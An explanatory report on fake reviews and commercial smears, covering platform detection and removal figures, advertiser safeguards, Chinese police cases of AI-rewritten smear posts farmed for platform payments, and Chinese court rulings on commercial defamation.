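A platform can remove a fake review without knowing who paid for it, so it can often act long before a court can. It also has records of the accounts, devices and purchases behind each review, which a victim may need a subpoena to see. Advertisers have less evidence, but their money funds many of these sites and sometimes the attacks.

### Checking that a reviewer is a customer

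A platform can check the person who writes a review, for example by asking for an email address or official ID. It can also match the review to an order. Which?'s *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews* describes brokers who used old accounts with a genuine history. Such accounts pass many checks on the person, but the platform can't match their reviews to an order if nobody placed one.

Requiring reviewers to have placed an order also shuts out some honest critics, such as a homeowner who walked away after a builder doubled the quote. Which? therefore wants mainly online retailers to make this check, since they already hold order records and wouldn't have to ask customers for anything more.

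A "verified" label on a review can mean less than shoppers think. In March 2026 Italy's competition regulator fined the review site Trustpilot €4 million. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026), the company had not adequately checked that reviews were authentic, including some it had labelled as verified. Its tools also let businesses choose which customers to invite to write reviews, so a firm could raise its rating without fake reviews by inviting only its happiest customers. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice centre, reports that the regulator was concerned during the investigation that an average shopper might read the label as a guarantee. Trustpilot disputes the findings and plans to appeal.

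### How a filter can catch praise and miss attacks

Large platforms use software to screen reviews before publishing them, and the software increasingly analyzes how reviewers behave. Google looks for conflicts of interest, links between suspicious accounts, and odd patterns at a business, such as a sudden influx of five-star reviews, according to its *Transparency Report*. The detector that Which? built for app stores also treated a high share of five-star reviews as a warning sign.

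These signals work well against fake praise because raising a rating takes many reviews. Suppose a shop has 40 reviews and an average of 4.8 stars. Its owner would need 40 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.9, and a surge like that stands out. A competitor needs only four one-star reviews to pull the average below 4.5, and four bad reviews in a month look like genuine complaints. The shop would then need 76 new five-star reviews to get back to 4.8.

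Fake praise is easier to trace than fake criticism, because the platform can compare the reviewer's device with those the owner uses. Deleting negative reviews is also riskier for a platform than deleting positive ones. A furious customer who opens an account to complain about one shop looks much like a hired attacker, and a platform that deletes too many such reviews hides real faults from shoppers.

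The training data may add to the problem. Google trains its models on reviews it already knows to be fake or genuine, so if most of the known fakes are praise, the models have few examples of attacks to learn from. Lu and colleagues designed part of JD.com's detector around the promotional wording and reused pictures that deceptive reviews often contain, but a false complaint about a faulty kettle doesn't need to include either.

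A filter with this weakness could still appear effective. In the invented example below, the filter catches 90 percent of fake praise but only 20 percent of fake attacks.

| | Fake praise | Fake attacks | All fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 810 | 20 | 830 |
| Published | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Attacks would make up 10 percent of the fakes people submitted and almost half of those that shoppers saw, but the platform would report that they were only 2 percent of the 830 fakes it had caught.

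Tripadvisor's figures could hide something similar. Its head of trust and safety, Becky Foley, divides fake reviews into four categories. NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* reports that 54 percent that year were "boosting", in which a business or its associates praise the business, 39 percent were "member fraud" and 4.8 percent were paid reviews. That leaves about 2 percent, or some 60,000 reviews, for "vandalism", the category that covers attacks. Foley says it is a misconception that most fakes are vandalism, and she is probably right. But her figures cover only the fakes that Tripadvisor caught, and the member-fraud and paid categories may contain attacks too. The figures also don't show how many of the vandals worked for competitors.

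### Pauses, warnings and demands for money

*New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, by Google product manager Samantaray (2026), describes protections against fake one-star reviews that Google announced in April 2026. After a sudden spike in spam reviews, Google removes the fakes, pauses new reviews, alerts the owner and shows shoppers a banner explaining the pause. Yelp can also stop people posting when a business attracts sudden attention. In 2025 its alerts about such surges led it to remove more than 80,000 reviews in the United States.

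An attacker can avoid triggering a pause by posting two reviews a week for ten weeks instead of 20 in one night. This creates no spike, but on average only about 11 of his reviews are on the page during that time. The possibility of a pause therefore weakens an attack even when it doesn't prevent it. When a pause does happen, it also blocks reviews from honest customers, including any who would have defended the business.

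Platforms use public warnings mainly to punish fake praise. In 2025, Yelp placed 363 alerts on the pages of businesses with suspicious positive reviews, and another 128 where it had evidence that someone was offering payment or other incentives to influence reviews. Tripadvisor lowers an offender's ranking for a year and puts a red badge on the pages of repeat offenders. Google can block new reviews of a business or hide all its existing ones.

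In a five-star bomb, these penalties fall on the victim. Google lets owners appeal, but they can't easily prove that they didn't buy the reviews. The sponsor of an ordinary attack has little to fear from a warning, because the platform can't put one on his page without knowing who he is. Even a deserved warning may leave the rating intact. In its undercover investigation, Which? found a business with a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour and a score of 4.9 stars from 974 reviews. First-time reviewers had left 91 percent of its five-star ratings.

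Google now also looks for extortion using fake one-star reviews, and victims can send it the demand as evidence. A competitor that posts fake reviews makes no demand, so its victims usually have to rely on ordinary complaints, which often fail. Members disputed 244,000 reviews on Tripadvisor in 2024, and 72 percent stayed up, though many of those may have been honest.

Some platforms also have rules about AI-written text. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews in 2025, and Tripadvisor removed 214,000 in 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025). Foley says most such reviews come from real travellers who used AI to polish their writing, so these figures are a poor measure of fraud. Video platforms more often rely on AI labels, which help when the uploader is honest or a detector works. A false story filmed on an ordinary phone needs no AI label, and viewers may trust it more without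 one. Even an accurate AI label doesn't show who paid for the video.

Platforms also share information, because a broker can sell reviews on many sites. The Coalition for Trusted Reviews, whose members include Amazon, Tripadvisor, Booking.com and Trustpilot, shares information about new fraud techniques and the names of fraud networks. In 2025, Yelp sent more than 1,020 reports to Facebook, Reddit and other sites about people trying to trade or pay for reviews. The sites acted on 60 percent of the reports and, as far as Yelp could tell, left the brokers' advertisements up in the other cases.

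### What a removal count measures

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11 percent of the 70 million submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Software found 91 percent of them, and more than 200 specialists handle complex cases, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). The Italian news agency 9colonne reported that Trustpilot removed 4.5 million, or 7.4 percent, in 2024. Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, but its *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives only "hundreds of millions" for 2025.

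| Platform and year | Reviews removed or blocked | Share of submissions | What software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 7.8 million fakes | 11% | Found 91% of the fakes removed |
| Google Maps, 2025 | More than 292 million, for any violation | Roughly 23% | No share given |
| Amazon, 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes | No share given | No share given |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 2.4 million, for any violation | 11% | Declined to recommend another 17% |
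| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 2.7 million fakes | About 9% | Rejected 7.3% of all submissions |

The platforms count different things, so the table can't show which of them does best. Google's total includes reviews that broke any of its rules. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* lists more than 240 million of these for 2024, while the company's separate count of fake and misleading reviews was 188 million. Yelp's 11 percent also includes reviews that disappeared when it closed an account for breaking its rules. Only Tripadvisor's total separates praise from attacks.

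Trustpilot's 91 percent figure is the share of removed fakes that its software caught, not the share of all fakes. The report doesn't show how many fakes got through. Trustpilot would have caught 89 percent of all fakes if it missed 1 million, but half if it missed 7.8 million.

A rising count of fake reviews could mean more fakes, better detection software or a broader definition. Trustpilot told investors it was seeing more fake reviews. Tripadvisor's count more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but Foley attributes the increase mainly to better detection, along with a stricter policy on reviews that businesses reward.

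Measuring how many fake reviews get past platforms' checks requires examining the reviews they publish. Which? paid for reviews of an invented company. One said in French that the company and its reviews were fake, and it appeared twice within two days. The test showed that fake reviews can get through, but not how often they do. Which? also cites British government research estimating that 11 to 15 percent of reviews were fake in the product categories it examined on popular shopping sites.

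Another approach is to track published reviews that disappear. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports a study that tracked 2.7 million reviews and found that 1.95 percent of new ones disappeared within seven days. That figure excludes reviews Google blocked before publication, and the reviews that disappeared were not necessarily fake. An audit of a random sample of published reviews would be more informative, but the auditor would need account and purchase records that only the platform holds.

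### Whether platforms do too little

Marketplaces can profit from fake praise through commissions, but review sites have a different incentive. Trustpilot sells subscriptions to the businesses reviewed on its site. It had 27,362 paying customers at the end of 2025 and revenue of $261 million for the year, according to its *Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026). The company also told investors that hosting more data makes it more valuable, which gives it a reason to want as many reviews as possible.

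Under this model, an attack can create demand for the platform's services. The shop that needs 76 five-star reviews to recover would want a tool for inviting satisfied customers to post reviews. No public evidence shows that Trustpilot tolerates attacks for this reason.

Grizzly Research, a short seller, accused Trustpilot of creating fake profiles to post negative reviews of businesses, then pressing those businesses to subscribe. Trustpilot rejected the accusation, according to Reuters' *Italy fines review platform Trustpilot $4.6 million for misleading consumers; shares slip* (2026). Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so the claim needs independent support. The Italian regulator's announcement provided none, but the regulator did find that Trustpilot had given consumers inadequate information about the services businesses pay for.

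The platforms reply that their business depends on trust. Trustpilot's chief executive, Adrian Blair, says the company keeps commercial decisions separate from its oversight of content, according to Edison Group's *Trustpilot*. Yelp says its software applies the same rules to every business and that no employee can override it for a particular business. The argument from trust is good for obvious fakes, which would drive readers away, but weaker for fakes that readers can't recognise. The shoppers Meng and colleagues tested did hardly better than chance at telling fake reviews from real ones.

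Osborne therefore wants regulators to make platforms detect fakes and punish the firms involved, by lowering their products in search results or banning them. She would also make social media companies vet their advertisers more carefully. She expects little from campaigns to educate shoppers.

### Advertisers as sponsors

A firm may sponsor an attack without its directors knowing. Mengniu blamed its campaign against Yili on a brand manager who had acted without permission, and Samsung's posts in Taiwan involved a marketing firm and a subcontractor.

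An advertiser can reduce this risk with contracts that require agencies and creators to disclose that they are being paid, and forbid them to mention a competitor without written approval and evidence for the claim. The same terms should bind subcontractors, and the agency should keep its instructions, drafts and payment records for the advertiser to inspect. Contracts won't stop a company that wants the attack, but if one manager or agency acts alone, the records should show who gave the order, which may deter managers who know this.

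Advertisers can also complain about each other without going to court. In the United States they can use the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for national advertising. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority takes complaints from competitors and the public. Both expect an advertiser to have evidence for its factual claims, which helps a victim who would otherwise have to prove in court that a claim was false. Neither awards damages, but both can ask a firm to change or withdraw an advertisement and refer the firm to public authorities if it refuses.

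These bodies work best when the advertiser is known. A kettle maker could challenge an influencer's video saying that its kettles leak if the video names or links to the competitor that paid for it. If the kettle maker faced 20 anonymous one-star reviews instead, it would have no advertiser to name, and neither body can force a platform or broker to hand over records.

### Advertisers as targets

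Traffic farmers depend on advertising, so advertisers can hurt them by pulling their ads. If a page earns $2 for every thousand views, a false story with 100,000 views brings in $200, and halving the rate cuts that to $100. Losing advertisers would hardly affect hired posters, because the sponsor pays them directly.

In China's car industry, organised commentators smear companies to pressure them into buying advertising, while small online outlets seize on product faults and falling sales to extract payment for kinder coverage. Li (2025), in *Crackdown on auto sector's hype machine signals a new era*, adds that the carmakers are not simply victims, citing an unnamed analyst who said few of them could deny having paid influencers or supplied them with so-called evidence.

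Many firms pay monitoring services to watch for sudden waves of criticism. An early warning lets a company answer a false story and save copies before the posts disappear. But it doesn't show who is behind the criticism, as Yili found in 2010.

Several Chinese carmakers, including Geely, Changan and Great Wall Motor, have set up reporting centres to collect evidence of online attacks. Carmakers have also offered cash rewards for tips. Rewards can reach people who know the sponsor, which filters can't do. Suppose five people at an agency know who the client is, and each has a 10 percent chance of naming the client for the reward. The chance that at least one talks is about 41 percent, compared with 2 percent in the earlier example of tracing a sponsor.

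Rewards also attract people with invented evidence, and a carmaker may be too ready to believe a tip that names a rival it already suspects. In July 2025 a vice-president of Li Auto publicly accused Onvo, a brand owned by its competitor Nio, of hiring influencers to attack Li Auto's new electric car. Onvo's president replied, "Why not call the police?" According to Li Auto, Onvo was cleared a day later. A payment record or a message from the client would justify a reward, but an insider's word alone should not be enough.

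The same companies can also use their influence against honest critics. Li reports that carmakers often demand that platforms remove videos they dislike, whether or not the videos are true. Platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and WeChat Channels usually comply, because they lack the resources to check the videos and depend on carmakers for advertising. This is a journalist's description of the industry and includes no count of requests or removals, but platforms have a clear financial incentive to comply. If a carmaker spends $5 million a year on a platform and refusing a request carries a 1 percent risk of losing that account, each refusal costs the platform $50,000 on average, and few videos earn that much.

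A driver who films a real brake failure can therefore lose his video in the same way as someone paid to fake one. Deletion can also make it harder for outsiders to investigate who was behind a smear. In September 2025 six Chinese agencies ordered platforms to also offer a one-click tool that links a company's rebuttal to the disputed post. The platform could then leave the video up without deciding who was right, and viewers could compare the two accounts. But the same order requires platforms to remove harmful material quickly, under threat of penalties, so a platform that can't tell a smear from a fair complaint still has good reason to delete both.

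## Mass-produced smears in China, 2025 to 2026

Chinese carmakers faced a flood of hostile posts in 2025, and some suspected their rivals. When police traced the accounts, they mostly found traffic farmers, who earned their money from the platforms' own payments to creators. Even without a sponsor, such posts may hurt a carmaker as much as a hired campaign would.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the police, state media and the carmakers. Police usually announced the cases before any trial, and they haven't published the payment records.

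In a small early case, police in Guangzhou said in January 2025 that they had punished someone who collected criticism of one company, had an AI tool rewrite it and posted the results. 鄢 reports in *用AI洗稿造谣某公司,一网民被广州警方处罚* that the person published more than 230 pieces in about a year and drew 3.4 million views. An officer said that some platforms pay by clicks and replies, whereas earlier rumour-mongers had tried to extort money from the company they attacked.

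### The Yantai arrests

In July 2025 Xiaomi, Li Auto and Huawei's car alliance began complaining about articles attacking their electric cars. Investigators reviewed more than 3,000 of these articles over four months, according to Mothership's *12 people in China arrested for spreading fake news about Xiaomi, Huawei* (2025). Some were fake customer reviews. On 17 December police in Yantai, a city in Shandong province, announced that they had arrested 12 people, seized more than 1 million yuan and closed over 8,000 accounts.

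The suspects used software to search the web for the carmakers' names, then had AI rewrite the results. In one example reported by the legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026), someone had joked online that they had caught a strange illness since switching to a Li Auto, because they now charged the car every day to save on petrol. They wondered whether all owners of plug-in hybrids had the same problem. The rewritten version kept the strange illness but replaced the joke with a made-up complaint that the new model had massage seats and a fridge but still had the same old battery.

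At least one of the victims had suspected a competitor or an extortionist, but police told the newspaper that the suspects had charged nobody a fee and made no demands. A couple who led one of the gangs said a platform had paid them more than 50 times in recent years, about 1.8 million yuan in total. Both had worked in online media, and police had detained them before over negative posts. Members of another gang, most of whom had only a secondary education, said they also did it for platform payments.

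Police described the writing as "zero-cost", so the smear groups' main expense was probably the accounts. One group used more than 30 agency accounts to control over 8,000 personal ones. The agencies, called multi-channel networks (MCNs), manage many creators. An agency account usually cost at least 10,000 yuan, and a personal account with a verified name cost a few tens of yuan. At 10,000 yuan per agency account and 30 yuan per personal account, the whole set would have cost about 540,000 yuan.

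Platform payments explain why people would post these articles, but someone else could also have paid them. The police finding still deserves some weight because it contradicts what the victims had suspected. On the day of the announcement, Li Auto's legal department called the suspects an organised "black PR" group, according to Deep News' *Li Auto Vows Legal Action Against Organized Smear Campaigns Targeting Product Quality* (2025). That term usually suggests smears for hire, which is not what the police described.

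### What a post earned in Shanghai

Three months later, police in Shanghai arrested two people, Liang and Guo, after complaints from carmakers including Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo. The pair ran about 4,000 accounts from five computers and three virtual servers, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Their AI tools could rewrite more than 100 articles in five minutes. They published about 700,000 posts, which drew 80 million views and earned them just over 80,000 yuan.

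According to the news site 环球网, the pair looked for disputes about carmakers and had AI turn them into new articles, with phrases such as "trust has collapsed". An officer gave the example of a car battery that leaks and catches fire after a crash. The rewritten article may leave out the crash, so that the car seems to have burst into flames during an ordinary drive. The platforms paid the bonus only to newly registered users, so the pair needed many accounts. When an account's bonus shrank, they switched to another.

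Their income is about 0.11 yuan a post, or 1 yuan per thousand views. The table compares this with the cost of writing a post. The cost for a hired writer is based on an assumed wage of 20 yuan an hour and an assumed five minutes per post. The cost for AI is based on the GPT-4o mini prices from the earlier calculation, with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

| | Per post | For 700,000 posts |
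|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.11 yuan | 80,000 yuan |
| Writing by AI | about 0.005 yuan | about 3,600 yuan |
| Writing by a hired person | 1.67 yuan | about 1.17 million yuan |

The Shanghai posts averaged only 114 views each. A hired writer would have had to finish one every 20 seconds to cover his own wages, and the pair would have lost more than a million yuan if they had hired writers. Farming traffic with posts that so few people see makes sense only if the writing is almost free. The Guangzhou poster's pieces averaged nearly 15,000 views each, and at the Shanghai rate each would have earned about 15 yuan, enough to pay a writer for three quarters of an hour.

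Liang and Guo's 4,000 accounts must have been cheap too, unless the 80,000 yuan was what remained after expenses. Each account carried about 175 posts and earned about 20 yuan. In a later case, name-verified accounts cost 20 to 50 yuan each, and at those prices the accounts would have used up all the income.

The pair's income did not depend on the damage they did. Suppose that one view in a million put off a buyer, and that each lost sale cost a carmaker 10,000 yuan in profit. The posts would then have cost the carmakers 800,000 yuan, ten times what the pair earned. A competitor deciding whether to attack has to consider how many of the lost buyers it will win. Traffic farmers earn the same wherever the buyers go, so they can profit from attacking a company even in a market with dozens of sellers.

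A company could still have paid Liang and Guo to target its rivals. In April 2026 police were still investigating whether any companies were behind them. Police suspect the pair of illegal business operations, an offence that covers knowingly publishing false information for profit. An individual can face charges after illegally earning 20,000 yuan, a quarter of what the pair reportedly made.

NIO said it would also sue those responsible for its losses. It had already won four cases against account operators, according to Internet Info Agency's *Over 4,000 Self-Media Accounts Smear NIO* (2026). The courts ordered the operators to apologise and pay compensation, but the published summaries don't mention a competitor.

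Another case announced by the Shanghai police did involve businesses that stood to gain. An account posing as a medical academy's cell centre claimed that a leading hospital was working with it to treat kidney disease with stem cells. The hospital said the claim was made up. The company behind the account wanted to attract patients for other medical institutions it worked for, and an officer said the company might receive a share of the fees. Police punished two of the company's staff but announced no action against the institutions.

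### Larger operations in Xi'an and Jinzhong

Xiaomi reported further cases in 2026. In June, police in Xi'an announced that they had caught three MCNs and 14 people who used AI to make false videos and posts about the company. According to *西安警方打掉AI造谣团伙* (于 and 许, 2026), the suspects matched the material to accounts at random and published it in bulk. In response, a Xiaomi executive reminded "some friends" in related industries that there is money they should not earn. He may have meant the MCNs or whoever he believed was paying them.

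The most detailed reports on the money come from Jinzhong, in Shanxi province. In August police there said that three people had registered more than 50 MCNs, using over 90 small businesses in their own and other people's names. They had attached thousands of bought accounts to these agencies and used AI to rewrite stories about companies in the news. According to 凤凰网科技's *山西晋中网安破获新型网络水军案* (2026), the platform paid out more than 1.6 million yuan, of which the three made over 500,000. Police had by then checked more than 50,000 financial transactions, which is better evidence of where the money came from than a confession alone.

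| Case | People caught | Accounts | Money reported | Who paid, according to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yantai, December 2025 | 12 | Over 8,000 | Over 1 million yuan seized | Platforms |
| Shanghai, March 2026 | 2 | About 4,000 | Over 80,000 yuan earned | Platforms, with an inquiry into other companies |
| Xi'an, June 2026 | 14 | No figure given | Over 340,000 yuan involved | Not stated |
| Jinzhong, August 2026 | 3 | Over 9,000 | Over 1.6 million yuan paid out | Platform |

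Prosecutors in Jinzhong charged the three with violating citizens' personal information, because they had bought accounts registered in other people's names. This charge is easier to prove, since prosecutors don't have to show that any particular article about Xiaomi was false, but it also means a trial may reveal little about the smears.

### The 14 cases of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of online rumours about companies, most of them about cars. Each case involved one person. The state broadcaster's full list, *编造智驾事故、AI生成假车祸视频 多人因编造涉企谣言被罚* (央视新闻, 2026), attributes ten cases to a desire for attention and followers and four to venting personal feelings. Police did not mention a competitor commissioning the rumours in any of the cases.

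AI played a smaller part than in the earlier cases. Two of the 14 people used it to make videos of car crashes that never happened, and Xiaomi said it had reported both. Two others falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Most of the rest invented accidents, including one in which a car killed a repair worker on a bridge and then fell onto a cruise ship.

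Thirteen people received administrative penalties, which can reach ten days' detention and a fine of 1,000 yuan under the law the broadcaster quoted. The other person, a man in Shanghai, faced criminal measures.

Four of the 14 had accused a company of running smears. The man in Shanghai claimed that a company organised "black PR" against its competitors. A man in Fujian said that a company had hired a water army and used AI video to blame another firm for its own cars' accidents. A man in Guangxi claimed that a company had spent 100 billion yuan on smearing others, using tens of thousands of bloggers and paying a few hundred yuan per video. The fourth, in Gansu, made similar claims about a company's spending.

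Police called all these claims false but didn't explain how they had checked them. The claim of 100 billion yuan spent on smears is absurd, but it is quite plausible that a company would pay bloggers a few hundred yuan for a video, although that doesn't show that this one did. An agency employee who knew of a real commission would take a serious risk by describing it in public, especially without documents. The rewards that carmakers offer for tips may partly reduce that risk, because an insider can report privately, but then a competitor decides what the public learns.

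The August list is also a selection, and the ministry doesn't say how it chose the cases. Police investigated more than 170 cases of AI-made rumours in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). In November the ministry released ten more AI cases, none of which involved one company attacking another. The motive was attention in eight of them, one involved an angry fan of a performer, and in the last someone used a public figure's likeness without permission to sell goods, according to 全国网络辟谣's *2026年度使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例公布* (2026).

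A smear that a competitor ordered might not appear on such lists, because police can treat it as a different crime. Officers in Shijiazhuang, whom Xiaomi thanked in June for solving another case, said that spreading false claims for pay can amount to the crime of damaging a business's reputation, according to 凤凰网科技's *石家庄警方破获针对小米商业诋毁案，造谣水军面临刑事追责* (2026). The officers didn't say who had attacked Xiaomi or why.

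### Li Auto's accusation

In April 2026 Li Auto's founder, Li Xiang, said that a rival had used marketing accounts to post misleading comparisons and negative comments about his company. He did not name the rival, but according to Zhou, in *Li Auto alleges smear campaign, with remarks pointing to Dongfeng Nissan*, he appeared to mean Dongfeng Nissan, which had just launched an SUV that overlapped with two of Li Auto's models. Dongfeng Nissan replied that it competed fairly and respected its peers.

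Li Auto's lawyers said they had found a surge of similar posts that compared its cars unfavourably with the rival vehicle. The posts came at similar times and from a concentrated set of internet addresses. This is fair evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show that a competitor was involved. The Yantai accounts had also behaved abnormally, and police traced them to people who wanted payments from platforms. The comparison with one car is better evidence of a competitor's involvement because it shows who might benefit, but a traffic farmer could choose the same comparison because arguments between fans of two brands draw comments. Dongfeng Nissan's role is therefore only an allegation. Li Auto had also accused Nio's Onvo brand the year before, and later said Onvo had been cleared.

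Li Auto has had more success against the people who publish the posts. It reported a media company in Jiangxi province for using AI to mass-produce false content, and the company apologised publicly, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated False Content Leads to Legal Action and Public Apology in China* (2026). The summary doesn't name a client.

Some evidence suggests that carmakers or their agencies pay for attacks. *从论坛灌水到用AI造假,汽车行业黑公关乱象调查*, an investigation by the state broadcaster's website 央视网, reports that a blogger with 600,000 followers charged up to 18,000 yuan for a short video and 38,000 for a long one, and more for attacks. Some agencies reportedly made millions from a single deal to praise one brand and disparage another. A man who had spent eight years handling public opinion for a state-owned company traced the practice to carmakers that organised their own employees on internet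 forums.

These prices suggest that police may be looking for sponsors in the wrong part of the market. At 18,000 yuan, a short video costs more than 150,000 times what the Shanghai pair earned per post. The sponsor gets a well-known blogger whose audience trusts them, while most of the 700,000 posts reached hardly anyone. A few videos by popular bloggers would also look much less suspicious than thousands of accounts posting the same complaint. The large police cases show that traffic farming can look like a rival's campaign, but they are weak evidence about how often rivals hire well-known bloggers.

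### Competitors whom courts held liable

On 9 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court, 最高人民法院 (2026), published nine unfair-competition cases as examples to follow. In four, a business had misused or attacked another's products, reviews or promotional videos. The court removed most of the companies' names.

The head of a Sichuan company searched for its software, which businesses use to track purchases, sales and stock, and found that the top results led to a competitor's website. The competitor had used AI to produce tens of thousands of articles, with titles about how good a particular program was or how to use it. Each article about the Sichuan company's software linked to the competitor's software. A court in Wuxi found that this diverted customers and polluted the web with junk, and awarded 3,000 yuan, according to 马 (2026), in *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权*.

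This is a proved case of a firm harming a competitor with AI-written fake reviews, but it was hardly a smear. The court objected that the articles were invented and took the competitor's customers, but it didn't find that they had damaged the competitor's reputation. The judge, Li Hao, compared the conduct to painting your own advertisement on every other company's door. The sponsor was easy to identify because the firm had published the articles on its own website and linked them to its own product.

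In the altered livestream case, a media company took clips of a performer recommending a face mask and changed the sound so that the performer seemed to recommend another brand. It posted the clips from three accounts with links to buy that brand, which also left an obvious trail. The companies with the exclusive right to use the performer's clips sued. The court held that false advertising covers lies about who is promoting a product, as well as lies about the product itself, according to the court newspaper 人民法院报's *司法“亮剑”，守护统一大市场公平与活力* (2026). The published accounts don't say whether the company used AI to alter the sound, which would make this a deepfake of another business's endorser.

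Sun, the legal representative of a new-energy company, directly attacked a competitor's "blade battery" in a video comparing it with his company's solid-state battery. He took footage of someone else's test of the blade battery and spliced together the shots of the puncture and the fire, so that the battery seemed to ignite the moment a nail went in. The video then showed his company's battery surviving nails, an electric drill and bricks. The court found commercial defamation and awarded a little over 100,000 yuan, according to *硬蹭《狂飙》卖酒，赔偿500万元* (2026) in the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报.

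In the last of the four, a company selling household goods compared food supplements in a video and claimed, without any test results, that a rival's calcium, iron and zinc product was made of starch. The video hid the brand name but showed the packaging. Viewers recognised the product, and some posted screenshots of their refund requests, which are unusually direct evidence of lost sales. The court ruled that hiding the name made no difference if customers could still tell whose product it was.

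### The law behind the rulings

All four cases rest on China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025. The law explicitly bans false advertising and commercial defamation. A newer clause covers people who use technical means to disrupt another company's online service. The clause contains a general description, a list of examples and a catch-all for anything similar, as the financial news outlet 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026) explains.

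None of these bans fitted the AI-written reviews well, since the articles neither broke the Sichuan company's software nor necessarily insulted it. The court instead used the law's general clause, which requires businesses to act in good faith and follow commercial ethics. The Supreme People's Court says judges should apply that clause cautiously. That caution is sensible because companies often write about competitors' products on their own websites, and an honest comparison with a link at the end should remain legal. The volume of articles and their invented content made this case different.

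The revised law also helps against hidden sponsors, because it expressly covers a business that instructs someone else to spread false or misleading information about a competitor. It also bans a business from targeting another with fake transactions, fake reviews or malicious returns, directly or through others. A victim still has to prove that the business gave the instruction.

Commercial defamation in China can include statements that are partly true. In 2024 a host selling drinks on a livestream said that under a new national standard, liquor with added edible alcohol could no longer be called baijiu, China's traditional spirit. He then pointed out that the word did not appear on a certain brand's packaging. A court in Chongqing found this misleading because he had not distinguished the brand's baijiu from its fruit drinks or mentioned that several of its products were certified as pure-grain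 spirits. It awarded the brand's owner 300,000 yuan. The Supreme People's Court published the case without names, but *首次公布！主播“片面陈述竞品”构成商业诋毁，重庆酒企获赔30万元* (熊, 2026) matched its details to a dispute between the liquor maker Jiangxiaobai and the online retailer East Buy.

### Labels on AI-made content

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI services to add both a visible and a hidden label to the content they generate, and platforms that distribute the content have duties too, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026). The software firm in the Wuxi case deleted its articles before the rules took effect, so the court didn't have to decide what a missing label would have meant.

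Labelling a video as AI-generated helps only if the label stays on when others repost it. In February 2026, a video circulated of a delivery rider scooping spilled noodles back into their container, and viewers blamed the delivery company. The video's maker had labelled it as AI-generated, but another man had cropped out the label and reposted it. Shanghai police traced the video to the original and detained the man who had removed the label.

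### Who counts as a competitor

Chinese courts increasingly apply unfair-competition law to people who sell nothing similar to the victim's product. In one case, a blogger named Li posted a video in which a well-known map app seemed to guide him into a field of reeds. He had added the app's voice afterwards and given the video an insulting title. After the platform removed it, he posted sequels and sold goods through his account. The Shijingshan court in Beijing accepted that he and the app's owner did not compete directly, but held that using the app's name to draw viewers was a form of competition. It awarded the company over 90,000 of the 200,000 yuan it had claimed (张, 2026, *剪假导航视频骂“缺德地图”引流带货，博主构成商业诋毁赔9万元*).

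The court's vice-president, Gao Xuelin, explained the reasoning at a press conference in September 2026. According to 张 (2026), in *石景山法院：涉网络不正当竞争案中网络商业诋毁案数量显著上升*, judges now mainly consider whether the conduct harms another business and disrupts the market. Gao said some defendants pose as ordinary users to attack companies, and that defamation cases had risen markedly over three years.

In March 2026, a badminton blogger with more than a million followers posted a video in which his racket's strings, which he had cut himself, burst as he smashed a new type of synthetic shuttlecock. The video carried a note that it was fiction for entertainment, and he argued that he was not the manufacturer's competitor. The court found that he ran his account as a business and that ordinary viewers could still conclude that the shuttlecock damaged rackets. It awarded the manufacturer the full 250,000 yuan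 it had claimed, according to 法治日报's *玩梗”贬损商业信誉可能妨害公平竞争* (2026).

This approach lets a victim win against a traffic farmer without proving that anyone hired him. But it also makes a finding of unfair competition weaker evidence of who was behind an attack. The map blogger legally counts as a competitor, even though no map company was involved in his video. A rise in such cases is therefore not evidence that more firms are attacking their rivals.

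The wider reading also puts critics at risk. The rulings against both bloggers seem fair because they faked their videos, but a reviewer who earns money from an honest channel is also running a business in this sense, and may struggle to prove every complaint. The newspaper that published 熊's report also covered a car blogger who lost to three carmakers and owed them a total of 2.26 million yuan. He said he had taken no "dirty money" for his criticism.

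### Whether the damages deter

The sums vary widely, and the firms that were real competitors didn't always pay the most.

| Defendant | Sold a competing product? | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm with AI-written reviews | Yes | 3,000 yuan |
| Map blogger | No | Over 90,000 yuan |
| Battery maker with an edited test | Yes | A little over 100,000 yuan |
| Badminton blogger | No | 250,000 yuan |
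| Liquor seller on a livestream | Yes | 300,000 yuan |

A judge in the software case said the damages were small but the warning mattered more, according to 荔枝新闻's *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026). Other firms may well heed a warning from the country's highest court, but the money alone would not deter many of them. If each new customer brings in 1,000 yuan of profit, the software firm needed only three to cover the 3,000 yuan in damages. Its articles also targeted other companies. It would owe 150,000 yuan if 50 of them sued and won the same amount, but few companies will go to court for 3,000 yuan.

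Chinese courts can award far more when they know what the wrongdoer earned. In another of the nine cases, a contractor used a company's secret technology to win a project. The court treated the contractor's entire fee, about 44.6 million yuan, as the gain from the theft and added punitive damages, up to the amount the company had claimed. There is no such figure for a smear, since nobody knows how many buyers chose Sun's battery because of his video.

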